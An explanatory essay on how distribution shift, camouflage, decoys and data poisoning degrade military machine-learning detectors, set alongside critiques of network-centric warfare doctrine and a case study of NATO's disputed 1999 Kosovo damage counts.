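# Distribution shift in war: machine learning against an enemy who hides, fakes and changes the data

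## Fog, friction and distribution shift: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Distribution shift is a difference between the data the model is used on and the data its builders trained and tested it on. For example, a program that reads X-rays may do worse in a hospital with an older scanner. The same problem affects military programs that pick out vehicles in drone video or spot intruders in computer networks. The US Air Force asked the research institute RAND what AI cannot do for its forces. The resulting study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), has a whole volume on distribution shift in network defence. The researchers found that training data had to be recent as well as good.

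War adds an enemy who wants the model to fail. An army that suspects a program is looking for its tanks can cover them, repaint them, build wooden decoys or use other roads. The model's accuracy in earlier tests may then be a poor guide to how well it will work. Soldiers had a similar problem with scouts' reports and staff calculations long before computers, and the vocabulary they still use for it comes largely from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz.

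### Friction and fog

Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, uses the word friction in *On War* for whatever separates "real War from War on paper", such as error, chance, fatigue, delay and enemy action. He writes that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares friction to the troubles of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey by evening but finds no fresh horses at the post station, then hills, bad roads and darkness. No single mishap is serious, but they add up. Weather is another of his examples, since mist hides the enemy from a battery and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, a study from the later American dispute over whether technology could eliminate friction, counts eight sources of it in his work, including imperfect information, chance and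 the unpredictability of an opponent with its own will.

Fog is the uncertainty in war about where forces are, what they can do and what they intend. Clausewitz never wrote "fog of war", as Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war* points out, but he did write that three quarters of the factors behind military action lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. He thought most reports in war were false, and counted the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest sources of friction. He also criticized the theorists of his day for trying to reduce war to supply tables and the angles between lines of march. He objected that they calculated with fixed quantities when everything in war varies, and that they considered only one side when each side is always reacting to the other. Both objections also apply to a model's test score, which is measured on fixed data and doesn't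 account for how the enemy will react.

### What a test score predicts

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, and a detector also marks where in the picture the object is. Both learn what a tank looks like from labelled pictures. People collect the pictures, draw a box round each vehicle and type in its name. A training algorithm then runs the pictures through a model with millions of adjustable numbers, and the model gives every class a score for each picture. A formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far those scores are from the human label. The algorithm adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In use, an operator sets a threshold, and any object that scores above it raises an alarm.

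The training distribution is the range of cases in the training data and how often each occurs. The model learns any pattern in those cases that lowers the loss, sensible or not, so if most of the tanks in the pictures stand on churned mud, mud will count as evidence of a tank. An input unlike anything in the training data is out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese road sign in front of a car built for Europe. An ordinary classifier has no class for unfamiliar inputs, so it will give the sign a score for each of the classes it has.

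To learn how well the model works, its builders hold back part of the labelled data from training and count the model's errors on that part. This became the normal way to judge AI projects in the late 1980s through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had funded many projects that promised a lot and wanted to know whether there was any progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts this history and sets out three conditions that together let a held-out test predict the error on new cases. The model must be independent of the test data, the test examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as new cases, and there must be enough test examples.

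Collecting enough test pictures is easy. With 1,000 pictures and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy falls within two percentage points of the truth about 95 times in 100. Keeping the test set independent of the model is harder, because developers often try many models on the same test set and keep the best one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the chosen model's test error then understates its true error, sometimes substantially. In war, though, the problem is mainly that the test pictures and the targets may not come from the same distribution. If all the test pictures come from last summer's front, adding more of them won't show how accurate the model is on this winter's targets.

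The same limit applies to calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated detector labels objects "tank" with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are tanks. A commander can make good use of a mediocre detector if its confidence figures are trustworthy. But builders check calibration on held-out data too, and the result carries over only to similar data.

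### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input, here a picture, and y for its correct label. The chance of meeting each combination of the two is p(x, y), and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

where p(y | x) is the chance of a label given the picture, and p(x | y) the chance of a picture given the label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the three standard kinds of shift by holding one factor still while the other moves.

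In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct label for any given picture stays the same. Hodge and colleagues cite a vision model trained on daytime pictures that then has to work at night. Similarly, the correct label for a tank in snow is still "tank", but a detector trained in the desert has seen very few white backgrounds.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how common the classes are, p(y), while the members of each class look the same as before. For example, an army might move a tank detector from an armoured breakthrough, where one vehicle in three is a tank, to a quiet rear area, where one in three hundred is. Most of the detector's alarms may then be false, even though it tells tanks from trucks as well as before.

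Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of each label given an image, while the distribution of images stays the same. It can occur wherever the classes depend on a frame of reference, as "hostile" does. A white pickup that carried farmers in March may carry a mortar team under the same tarpaulin in April, and a captured tank may be used by the other side. Because the vehicles look the same as before, a better camera doesn't solve the problem.

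Real shifts are seldom of just one kind. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that the pure cases have been criticised as too narrow for common tasks, and analyses shifts in which inputs and class frequencies change together. In a winter offensive, for example, snow changes how the images look while tanks appear in them more often. Bigger models have not solved the problem. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks suggesting that even foundation models (large models meant for reuse across many tasks), including those built for a particular field, perform unevenly under different shifts.

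### Weather and enemies

Natural shift comes from causes unrelated to the model, such as snow, dust, a new sensor or a loose camera mount. It can still be severe. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), funded by DARPA and the US Army, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues flew a simulated drone over a simulated city and trained six detectors on 1,000 pictures each. One was trained on clear weather, and each of the others mainly on rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves. The team scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real objects found). The clear-weather detector scored 0.68 on new clear-weather pictures, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three sets with several kinds of weather at once.

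The scores of the other five detectors fell less. On the first mixed set they scored between 0.55 and 0.57, and the one trained on maple leaves did as well as any, but on the hardest set none scored above 0.32. The fog was simulated, so the exact figures may not transfer to a real drone, but training on one kind of bad weather seems to have helped with the others. Snow is also much the same each winter, and it doesn't get heavier in response to a better detector.

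Opponent-chosen shift is distribution shift that an enemy causes on purpose to make a model fail. Computer-security researchers met it early, when attackers rewrote their malicious traffic to get past a filter. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) distinguishes it by three features: only the malicious examples change, the attacker first probes the deployed model and bases the change on it, and the aim is always to degrade the model's performance. The probing and the aim carry over to war, but the change is no longer limited to malicious examples, because an army can also fill the landscape with things that are not targets.

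An enemy can cause distribution shift in four ways. It can hide real targets or make them hard to recognise, using nets, branches, smoke or a barn roof. It can add fake targets, such as inflatable tanks. It can change how real targets look or behave, so that they remain in plain sight but in a form missing from the training data, such as a tank with a cage welded over its turret or supplies that now travel in civilian vans. It can also corrupt the data the model receives by jamming sensors, sending false position signals or doctoring training pictures.

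The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates attacks on a model in use, which alter its inputs, from poisoning attacks, which tamper with its training. Retraining on fresh battlefield data is the obvious response to nets, decoys and new paint, but it also gives the enemy a chance to poison that data, a particular danger for a force that retrains often. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how planted examples can trigger a false alarm when nothing has changed, or stop a model from adapting to a real change.

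Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how camouflage affects a vehicle detector. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, they trained the detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on web photographs of real vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral covers, which mask heat and radar as well as colour. The detector's mAP, a score out of 100 for both locating a vehicle and naming its type, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The photographs were close-ups with the vehicles mostly in clear view, so the drop came mainly from trouble telling one type from another. A detector on a distant drone would first have to find the vehicle, which is harder.

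The team recovered part of the loss by using an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. With plain black bars across the pictures instead, the score was 62.6. The painted pictures did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, which the editing model had apparently seldom seen. The detector scored 70.9 on it with the painted pictures and 75.4 without them. The score rose to 76.5 only after the team tuned the editing model on 14 photographs of real multi-spectral camouflage. Applying this more heavily raised that score to 79.8 but made the detector worse at camouflage overall.

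The repair worked because somebody had taken those 14 photographs, and in a war the enemy strongly influences how many such photographs exist. The test was also fairly easy, because the crews who hung the nets were not working against this detector, and nobody rehung a net after seeing what it missed. A repair that works for one change may not work for others. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that learn by trial and error and found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the environment had changed.

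### Three hundred decoys

Faking does a different kind of damage, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a detector searches an area that holds 100 real vehicles and 1,000 other objects, such as sheds, tractors and rocks. It flags 90% of the vehicles and 10% of everything else. The enemy then sets out 300 decoys, and the detector flags 90% of them too.

| | Before the decoys | After the decoys |
|---|---|---|
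| Real vehicles flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other objects flagged | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Decoys flagged | none present | 270 of 300 |
| All alarms | 190 | 460 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 20% |

The detector still finds 90% of real vehicles, so a tester who checks it only against real vehicles will correctly report the same result before and after the decoys arrive. But an alarm is now less than half as likely to indicate a real vehicle. A commander who fires once at every alarm will go from about two shots for each real vehicle to about five.

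A little of this fall is ordinary label shift, since real vehicles now make up a smaller share of the objects in the area. If the enemy had put up 300 more sheds instead, they would have produced 30 more false alarms, and 41% of alarms would still be right. The rest of the fall comes from what the new objects look like, which raises the proportion of non-vehicles flagged from 10% to 28%. Calibration also suffers. If the detector's average confidence in its alarms was 47% when 47% of them were right, it stays at about 47% when only 20% are.

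Raising the threshold does not solve the commander's problem. If the detector cannot tell a decoy from a vehicle, any threshold lets both through in the same proportion, three decoys to each vehicle. Even a threshold strict enough to exclude every shed and rock would leave at most one alarm in four correct. Checking for out-of-distribution inputs also helps little, because a good decoy resembles the training pictures. Doing better requires other evidence, such as engine heat, tracks in the mud or whether the object moves over a few hours. The enemy can fake some of this too, with extra effort or expense, and can see which decoys draw fire and build more of those.

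## Network-centric warfare and its critics

A commander who can't tell decoys from vehicles needs more evidence. In the 1990s, a group of American officers and officials planned to supply much more of it by linking satellites, aircraft, radars, headquarters and weapons in one network, so that any unit could use what any other unit saw. They called this network-centric warfare. They hoped for information dominance, the idea that one side can know so much more than the other that it controls the fight. The Pentagon adopted the doctrine in the early 2000s. Its critics wrote mostly about soldiers, radars and staff work, but they were asking what happens to an information advantage once an enemy starts working against it.

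### The system of systems

Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an early version of the idea in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996). He grouped new military technology into sensors, the computers and radios that turn sensor data into orders, and precise weapons. The Pentagon planned and paid for these items separately, but he thought most of their value would come from using them together. He expected the combination to give American forces "dominant battle space knowledge", which covered everything from automatic target recognition to the enemy's plans. In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), he wrote that American forces would soon be able to watch a battlefield 200 miles on a side, day or night, in any weather.

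The Joint Chiefs put a similar hope into official policy in 1996 with *Joint Vision 2010*, a plan that made information superiority the basis for manoeuvre, precise strikes, protection and supply. Two years later Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, an engineer working for the Joint Chiefs, set out network-centric warfare in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They proposed three connected grids, for sensors, command and weapons. *Network Centric Warfare*, published by Alberts, Garstka and Stein in 1999, gives the fullest statement of the doctrine and defines it as a way to increase combat power by networking "sensors, decision makers, and shooters".

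Alberts and colleagues took much of their evidence from business. Wal-Mart's tills, for example, passed sales data straight to suppliers, so General Electric's factory was notified as soon as a shop sold one of its light bulbs. The group warns against copying business wholesale, but thinks the basic way of creating value is the same in business and war. An important difference is that shoppers, unlike an enemy, have no reason to disguise what they do.

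### From network to combat power

A 2001 Pentagon report to Congress stated the theory as a chain of claims, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. A well-networked force shares information better. Sharing and collaboration improve the information and give units a common picture of the battle, which lets them coordinate among themselves and lets commanders decide faster. All this makes the force much more effective. Each step depends on conditions that the list doesn't include.

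The claim about sharing is the most plausible, but sharing can fail simply because equipment is incompatible. Garstka told Onley (2004), in *Net-centric approach proven in Iraq*, that ground-attack aircraft with one kind of data link worked very well with army units that had compatible equipment, but performed far worse with other units. Sharing also requires the links to survive enemy attack. Owens thought communications were becoming harder to disrupt and gave fibre-optic cable as an example, but moving tanks and aircraft relied on radio.

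The next step, from sharing to awareness, assumes that the enemy does not change what the sensors report, and this is the assumption that matters most here. Alberts and colleagues blame much of the fog of war on a force's failure to pool what its members already know, and the rest on sensors that have too short a range or cannot tell objects apart. They explain friction as a variant of Murphy's law, made worse by poor communication. Neither explanation includes an enemy who alters the data. Elsewhere in the book, they predict that if weapons can reliably kill whatever sensors can see, the other side will use disguise and stealth, and the battlefield will become a place for "hide and seek". But they don't apply this prediction to their account of how networks reduce fog.

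They do worry about enemies who hack the network, and recommend testing it against such attacks. But a decoy can cause a false report even when every part of the network works properly. The sensor reports an object that looks like a tank, the link delivers the report, and the map displays it in the right place. In the earlier example of 300 decoys, a perfect network would have delivered 270 extra false alarms to everyone on it.

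Self-synchronisation is the doctrine's name for units coordinating without orders from above. It requires at least two networked units, a shared picture, and agreed rules for what to do in a given situation. Cebrowski told GCN (1998) that operations this complex worked best when organised from the bottom up. F-18 aircraft already reported their fuel and weapons automatically, so the carrier's crew could reorder the landing queue and bring up the right bombs before the aircraft arrived. No one on the carrier has a reason to falsify that data. But when the shared picture concerns the enemy, who does have a reason to deceive, one false report can send many units to the wrong place together.

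A 1978 naval exercise, which Alberts and colleagues describe with approval, shows why separate views can be valuable. Australian F-111 pilots flew hard manoeuvres to confuse American radar and got through a battle group's defences. American F-14 crews had the F-111s on their own radar, but a controller on a ship sent the crews towards targets that didn't exist. The navy responded by letting F-14 crews attack on their own judgment unless a commander stopped them. This supports trusting people close to the action. But the crews were right because their picture differed from the controller's, so the exercise is a weaker argument for a common picture.

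In theory, a force that decides faster can remove the enemy's options one after another until none is left, which the doctrine calls lockout. Alberts and colleagues illustrate this with an analysis of attacks on anti-aircraft missile sites. When aircraft acted separately, using radar-homing missiles, they destroyed almost no sites because the crews knew about these missiles and changed their behaviour. Networked sensors, together with longer-range army missiles, destroyed nearly all of the sites. Alberts and colleagues mention no new countermeasure by the crews against this second method. They then argue that an enemy who loses half of something important at the outset also loses his strategy, and that this "stops wars". This conclusion assumes that the enemy needs what he has lost and will not look for another way to fight.

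### Counting the links

To explain why large networks should be so powerful, the doctrine's supporters used Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the computer industry. In a network of N nodes, each can contact N − 1 others, so the number of possible contacts is

N × (N − 1) = N² − N

Ten nodes allow 90 contacts and a hundred allow 9,900. Alberts and colleagues say that the network's potential value grows with the square of the number of nodes. (They also call this growth exponential, which is wrong. Exponential growth is eventually far faster.)

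The formula counts possible contacts regardless of what information passes through them. If one unit in a hundred mistakes a decoy for a rocket launcher and the others trust the shared map, the other 99 make the same mistake. Many contacts are also of little use. Gunderson (2009), in *Network-Centric Warfare (NCW)*, a sympathetic review of the doctrine after ten years, mentions later research suggesting that value may grow only as N log N. Going from 10 nodes to 100 would then multiply the value by 20 instead of 100. Gunderson doesn't think this difference matters much. He is more concerned that nodes are not equally useful and that people can process only so much data.

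In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a 1998 reply to Cebrowski and Garstka, the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes proposed as a corollary to the law that the complexity of a system grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and that its reliability falls as complexity rises. He gives no derivation, and there is no reason to prefer his cube to their square. Neither formula predicts how much a network will help in a battle, because that depends on what information the nodes hold and whether it is true.

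### Friction on both sides

Barry Watts, a retired Air Force officer, made the most systematic case that friction is permanent. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* he gave three main reasons technology would not eliminate it. People under stress can take in and judge only a limited amount of information. Much of what a commander needs to know is scattered among many people and never reaches one place, a point Watts took from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. And war is nonlinear, so small events can have large and unpredictable effects.

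Watts also argued that friction is relative. A force can be confused, late and badly informed and still win if its opponent is worse off. He therefore accepted that better information could bring victory, and he expected both sides to keep trying to increase each other's friction. Owens had taken a very similar view, denying that he promised omniscience and writing that the side that significantly reduced its own fog and friction relative to its opponent's would win.

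The two men disagreed about whether technology could preserve this advantage for the United States. Owens accepted that any future opponent would "diligently and intelligently" try to counter the new system, but he argued that American forces would learn and adapt faster because they would know more about the course of the fight. An enemy who hides or plants decoys attacks that knowledge. Owens therefore assumed what he needed to show, that the Americans would still know more after the enemy had acted.

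The historian Alan Beyerchen made the fullest argument from nonlinearity in his 1992 article *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity, and the Unpredictability of War*. In a linear system, twice the input gives twice the output, and one can study the parts separately and add up the results. Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz saw war as a system in which neither is true. Because the two sides keep reacting to each other, one cannot analyze their plans separately and then combine the results. Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets. Beyerchen pointed out that a pendulum released over three magnets follows an irregular path, and that a tiny change in its starting point produces a quite different path.

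Better sensors improve forecasts in a chaotic system, but with diminishing returns. Hammes overstates the problem when he invokes the butterfly whose wings set off a distant storm and concludes that no one could ever measure enough. If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, a sensor ten times as accurate gives about 3.3 more hours of useful forecast, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 3.3 hours. A supporter of the network could fairly answer that it doesn't need long forecasts, since it keeps updating the picture. This is a good answer for weather and friendly fuel supplies, but against an enemy it works only if the updates are true.

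Alberts and colleagues also drew on ideas about complexity. They argued that modern war was becoming nonlinear, that planners could no longer break it into neat stages, and that armies should therefore give lower-level units more freedom. Beyerchen's argument gives some support to that advice, but much less to the promise of lockout, which requires knowing which options the enemy has left.

### An enemy who takes cover

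In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle asked how soldiers survive against weapons that can kill anything they hit. He traced the answer to the last years of the First World War, when armies facing massed artillery and machine guns learned to spread out, use cover and concealment, move in small groups and suppress the enemy with their own fire. Defenders also arranged their forces in depth and held some in reserve. Biddle called these methods the "modern system" and used the term "force employment" for the way an army uses its troops and weapons. He argued that better weapons since 1918 had mainly made poor force employment more dangerous for the armies that practiced it.

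A technology's success against one opponent can be a poor guide to how it will perform against the next. Biddle studied the 1991 Gulf War battle of 73 Easting, in which American armoured cavalry destroyed a larger Republican Guard force and suffered very few losses. The Iraqis had piled sand around their vehicles on the surface instead of digging them in properly. The piles revealed their positions and did not stop American shells. When researchers simulated the battle without such mistakes, American losses rose sharply, even though American technology stayed the same.

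Biddle studied the war in Afghanistan, where the enemy changed its behaviour during the campaign. In October 2001 American special forces could see Taliban positions from miles away and direct bombs onto them. Groh's chapter *Network-Centric Warfare*, which defends the doctrine, presents these small teams, some on horseback, as an example of what networked forces can do. By December, al-Qaeda fighters south of Kandahar were hiding in culverts and burnt-out vehicles, and advancing troops discovered them only when the fighters opened fire. Before Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American commanders concentrated their surveillance on an area of about ten kilometres by ten, but Biddle found that they had identified fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before ground troops made contact.

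Al-Qaeda's fighters lost that battle, but sensors had missed some of their positions. Poor networking can't explain this, because a network can share only what somebody has found. Afghanistan's mountains are hard to search, and better sensors might have found more of the fighters.

The same distinction underlies two interpretations of the battle of Mogadishu in October 1993, when Somali fighters shot down American helicopters and killed American soldiers. Alberts and colleagues list it among the events that better shared awareness might have prevented or improved. Hammes says the Americans lacked the information in the first place. Their sensors could not show what was inside buildings or distinguish fighters from civilians, and commanders did not know that the Somalis had brought large numbers of rocket-propelled grenades back into the city. But the Somalis knew where the Americans were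 based and how they would react to losing a helicopter. If Hammes is right, sharing information faster would have done little to help the Americans.

Hammes adds that an enemy can avoid the contest. He points to the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, in which Israeli forces could react much faster than their opponents but gained little by it, because the Palestinians were trying to outlast Israel's political will. Alberts and colleagues concede that speed is sometimes irrelevant or even harmful, and say that a network only makes it available. That is reasonable, but a commander still needs to know whether speed will help in the war he is fighting.

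### Certainty as a planning assumption

H. R. McMaster had commanded an American cavalry troop at 73 Easting, where he came upon the Iraqi tanks in a sandstorm. His 2003 paper *Crack in the Foundation* is about what happens when planners expect near-certainty about the enemy and design an army around it. A force that always knows where the enemy is can strike from a distance and avoid being surprised, so it can manage with less armour, fewer reserves and less ammunition. But if the information doesn't arrive, the force meets an unexpected enemy without the protection and spare strength to fight its way through.

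McMaster's complaint is therefore consistent with sensors being useful. A sensor may improve an army that keeps its reserves and weaken one that gives them up to pay for it. *Caught in the Net* (Mukunda and Troy, 2009), which summarises McMaster's objection to the image of a transparent battlefield, draws a parallel with the financial crisis of 2008, comparing specialised military units to banks that borrow heavily. A bank with $12 of debt for each dollar of its own can survive a bigger fall in the value of its investments than one with $40. Similarly, a unit built for one task may do it very well as long as the network brings other units to help with everything else, but it has little capacity to cope if they don't arrive.

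For every $1 of its own money, the first bank holds $13 of investments and the second holds $41. A fall of about 8% in those investments wipes out the first bank's own money, while a fall of about 2.5% wipes out the second's. The military figures are unknown. Mukunda and Troy advise the Pentagon to keep some slack, not to abandon networks, and McMaster wants armies to prepare for uncertainty as the normal condition.

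### How networks make friction

The critics so far accept that information technology reduces some friction. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, argued that it also creates friction. His 2020 book *Information Technology and Military Power* describes the daily work of keeping military information systems useful. Staff have to reconcile databases, convert file formats, repair connections, chase missing reports and agree on what the symbols on the screen mean. Each new system meant to reduce uncertainty about the enemy adds to this work, so some of the uncertainty moves from the battlefield to the headquarters.

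Lindsay finds that such systems sometimes succeed, as Britain's air defence did in 1940. Alberts and colleagues also use this case as an example of technology and organisation developing together. Radar stations and observers reported to rooms where staff combined the sightings and directed fighters. Lindsay argues that the system worked because the organisation suited the problem and the problem stayed fairly stable. German bombers had to cross the sea towards a limited set of targets, and the Germans soon stopped attacking the radar stations. If they had kept changing the problem, the same careful procedures might have become a handicap.

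His less successful case came from his own service with special operations forces in Iraq's Anbar province in 2007 and 2008. The unit had a very efficient system for finding and raiding individual insurgents. Its reports and databases described the province largely as a collection of people to capture or kill, though local politics mattered at least as much to the outcome. An enemy can benefit from such an omission without hacking the system. More data made the unit better at raids but gave it little reason to question its focus on them.

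Mukunda and Troy also warn that people can mistake the symbols on a command map for the things they represent. Designers decide years in advance which details the map will leave out. A toy tank on a sand table is obviously a simplification, but people more easily forget that a realistic icon backed by a computer model is one too. Banks had made the same error when they treated top credit ratings on bundles of risky mortgages as if they were the actual risk.

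Credit markets also show how a network can spread a failure. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, one money market fund lost $785 million. Frightened investors then pulled out of similar funds, and within a week banks' access to credit had shrunk by about $1 trillion. This is an analogy rather than a forecast, because panic among investors has no exact military equivalent. Owens, by contrast, expected spare routes to keep a command network working at reduced capacity after an attack. Spare routes do help when a link fails, but they also give a mistaken report more ways to spread.

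### Whether anyone tried it

Some supporters replied to the critics that the Pentagon had never properly carried out the doctrine. Gunderson, who makes this case in most detail, argues that its principles proved valid but that the US defence establishment largely ignored them, buying equipment through slow, separate programmes and keeping its forces on closed networks, cut off from the much larger internet. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, used cheap commercial technology, let its cells act on their own initiative and adapted quickly. In his view, al-Qaeda had practised network-centric warfare and gained an advantage from it.

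This criticism has some merit. Garstka himself described information sharing between aircraft and ground units as "hit or miss" in the short term, and said that networks in southern, northern and western Iraq differed a great deal. But in the same 2004 interview he said that almost every aspect of the operations described in his book had come to pass "in some capacity" during the invasion of Iraq. Nextgov's *Cebrowski sees transformation change* (2004) reported that Cebrowski, who by then ran the Pentagon's transformation office, had said in January 2004 that change was coming faster than leaders expected. In his foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, he also reported progress in Afghanistan and Iraq.

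The insurgency in Iraq then went badly for American forces. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* judges that the doctrine "didn't exactly fail" but had too simple an idea of information dominance. Gunderson shouldn't be held to everything Garstka said when the doctrine seemed to be working. But if supporters count the quick defeat of Saddam Hussein's army in April 2003 as evidence for the doctrine, they should also count the network's limits during the insurgency as evidence, rather than say that nobody had tried the doctrine.

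The definitions make the doctrine harder to test, because they let its supporters decide who had the information advantage after seeing who won. Alberts and colleagues define information superiority as a state in which a force derives a competitive advantage from its better information, so a force that knows more but gains nothing by it doesn't have information superiority. Gunderson's al-Qaeda example has a similar weakness, because he infers that al-Qaeda had superior information partly from the damage it did with few resources.

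The Pentagon also made a testable claim, which Groh quotes as its working hypothesis, that networked forces will outperform forces that are not networked. In May 2003 analysts compared a brigade equipped with Stryker armoured vehicles, about 75% of it networked, with results for a light infantry brigade without digital systems. In the training exercise, the light infantry brigade lost ten soldiers for every enemy loss and took 24 hours to reach decisions, while the Stryker brigade lost one for every enemy loss and took three hours. Groh calls the figures impressive but accepts that others may question the methods, and he notes that many of the proposed measures of information quality rely on subjective scores from 1 to 5. The brigades also had different vehicles, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the network.

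A fairer test would have compared similar units with and without the network, measured what each knew before the fighting began, and let the opposing side hide, deceive and change its methods between rounds. The results would have counted against the doctrine if the networked units knew no more about the enemy than the others, or knew more and did no better. Its supporters would also have had to say beforehand how much networking was enough, because otherwise they could have blamed any bad result on too little of it.

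Part of the chain would probably have passed. Laird (2026), in *From Revolution to Reality*, writes that the theorists of the 1990s underestimated "the adaptive intelligence of an adversary". But he also describes a device called Rover that did much of what they had hoped for. In the early 2000s, drone video went to distant command centres, and the ground controllers who directed air strikes could not see it. Users improvised a receiver from laptops and shop-bought electronics, and the time from finding a target to striking it fell from hours to minutes and eventually seconds. The drones were already filming what the controllers needed, so the controllers had lacked only a way to see the video.

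## Kosovo 1999, Millennium Challenge 2002 and Iraq 2003

A receiver like Rover helps much less when the enemy decides what there is to film. Between 1999 and 2003 American forces faced such opponents in Kosovo, in Iraq and in Millennium Challenge 2002, their largest war game until then. They won both wars, and the game's organisers considered it a success. But each time American forces badly misjudged something important about the enemy, and they took between a few hours and several months to find out.

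### Counting tanks from the air

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to make Serbian forces leave Kosovo, where they were driving out ethnic Albanians. It did not invade, so it relied mainly on aircraft, drones and satellites to find Serbian tanks and guns. Their sensors measured shapes, heat and radar signals, mostly from high altitude.

The Serbs changed the data NATO could collect by parking vehicles in woods, barns and villages and putting out dummy tanks and guns made of wood, canvas and plastic. With no NATO army advancing on them, they had little need to mass their forces. NATO also gave them time by planning for only three days of bombing. According to *True Blue*, a defence of the air campaign in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Serbian forces had scattered "in small knots" by the time the attacks on them picked up.

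Anti-aircraft crews hid their radars by switching them off. A radar-homing missile steers towards the radar's signal, so the crews transmitted briefly and then went silent, much like the crews in the missile-site example that Alberts and colleagues used to promote networked sensors. A silent battery can't aim at much, but NATO couldn't count it as destroyed. On 27 March one battery shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft, which showed that the threat was real. NATO pilots spent most of the war above 15,000 feet, where it is harder to tell a tank from a dummy, so the crews who kept their radars off helped the soldiers building decoys.

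On 10 June 1999, as the bombing stopped, the Pentagon gave its tally of destroyed equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* reproduces it. Six days later a Serbian general, Nebojsa Pavkovic, replied that his losses were tiny. NATO sent 35 experts into Kosovo that July, and General Wesley Clark, its supreme commander in Europe, published a lower count in September. In May 2000 Newsweek reported on an unpublished US Air Force study whose investigators had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing* compares Newsweek's numbers with the Pentagon's.

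| | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO, September 1999 | Verified on the ground, according to Newsweek | Serbian claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 122 | 93 | 14 | 13 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 222 | 153 | 18 | 6 |
| Artillery and mortars | 454 | 389 | 20 | 27 |

The columns do not all measure the same thing. NATO's September figures are for "successful strikes", which include damaged as well as destroyed vehicles, while the Newsweek figures depend on physical evidence. A British minister also described the 93 to Parliament as tanks and self-propelled guns together (Hansard, 2000). Investigators found 26 wrecks in that combined class, 14 tanks and 12 guns. The fair comparison is therefore 26 wrecks for 93 claimed hits, or 28%, which is much higher than the 15% implied by the 14 tanks that made the headlines. For carriers, the minister gave 12 wrecks for 153 claimed hits, or 8%.

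The rest of the dispute is about the missing wrecks. NATO said the Serbs had dragged damaged vehicles away, and they did have time to do so before they left Kosovo. A tank that was towed away and repaired still counts as a hit. But NATO's standard of proof was low. The experts visited 429 locations and interviewed witnesses, but The Independent reported that one source besides the pilot could be enough to confirm a claim. That source could be cockpit video, a photograph taken before or after the strike, a sighting by an air controller or a report from an informant.

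Checking a strike with video or photographs can repeat the original mistake. If a dummy looks enough like a tank to draw a bomb, a second look through a similar camera will probably confirm the kill. Inspecting the wreck in person is a much better check. The low share of carriers found as wrecks could mean that carriers are easier to tow than tanks, or that pilots more often mistook something else for a carrier. The counts alone can't settle which. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* rightly criticizes the press for treating the wreck count as the number of hits, but that doesn't mean all the other reported hits were real.

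Even NATO's revision cut the June figure for tanks by 24% and the figure for carriers by 31%. The Pentagon had said in June that the 122 tanks it counted as destroyed were 41% of the total, which implies that Serbia had about 300. Fourteen tanks would be about 5% of that. NATO leaders had begun to consider a ground invasion that spring, and it would have mattered a great deal to an invading army whether 180 or 285 tanks remained.

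Clark told CBS News and other reporters that "we struck enough", since the war had ended on NATO's terms. That is a reasonable defence of the campaign, but it does little to support the count, because the Serbian leadership had other reasons to give in, including the damage to power supplies, bridges and industry in Serbia itself.

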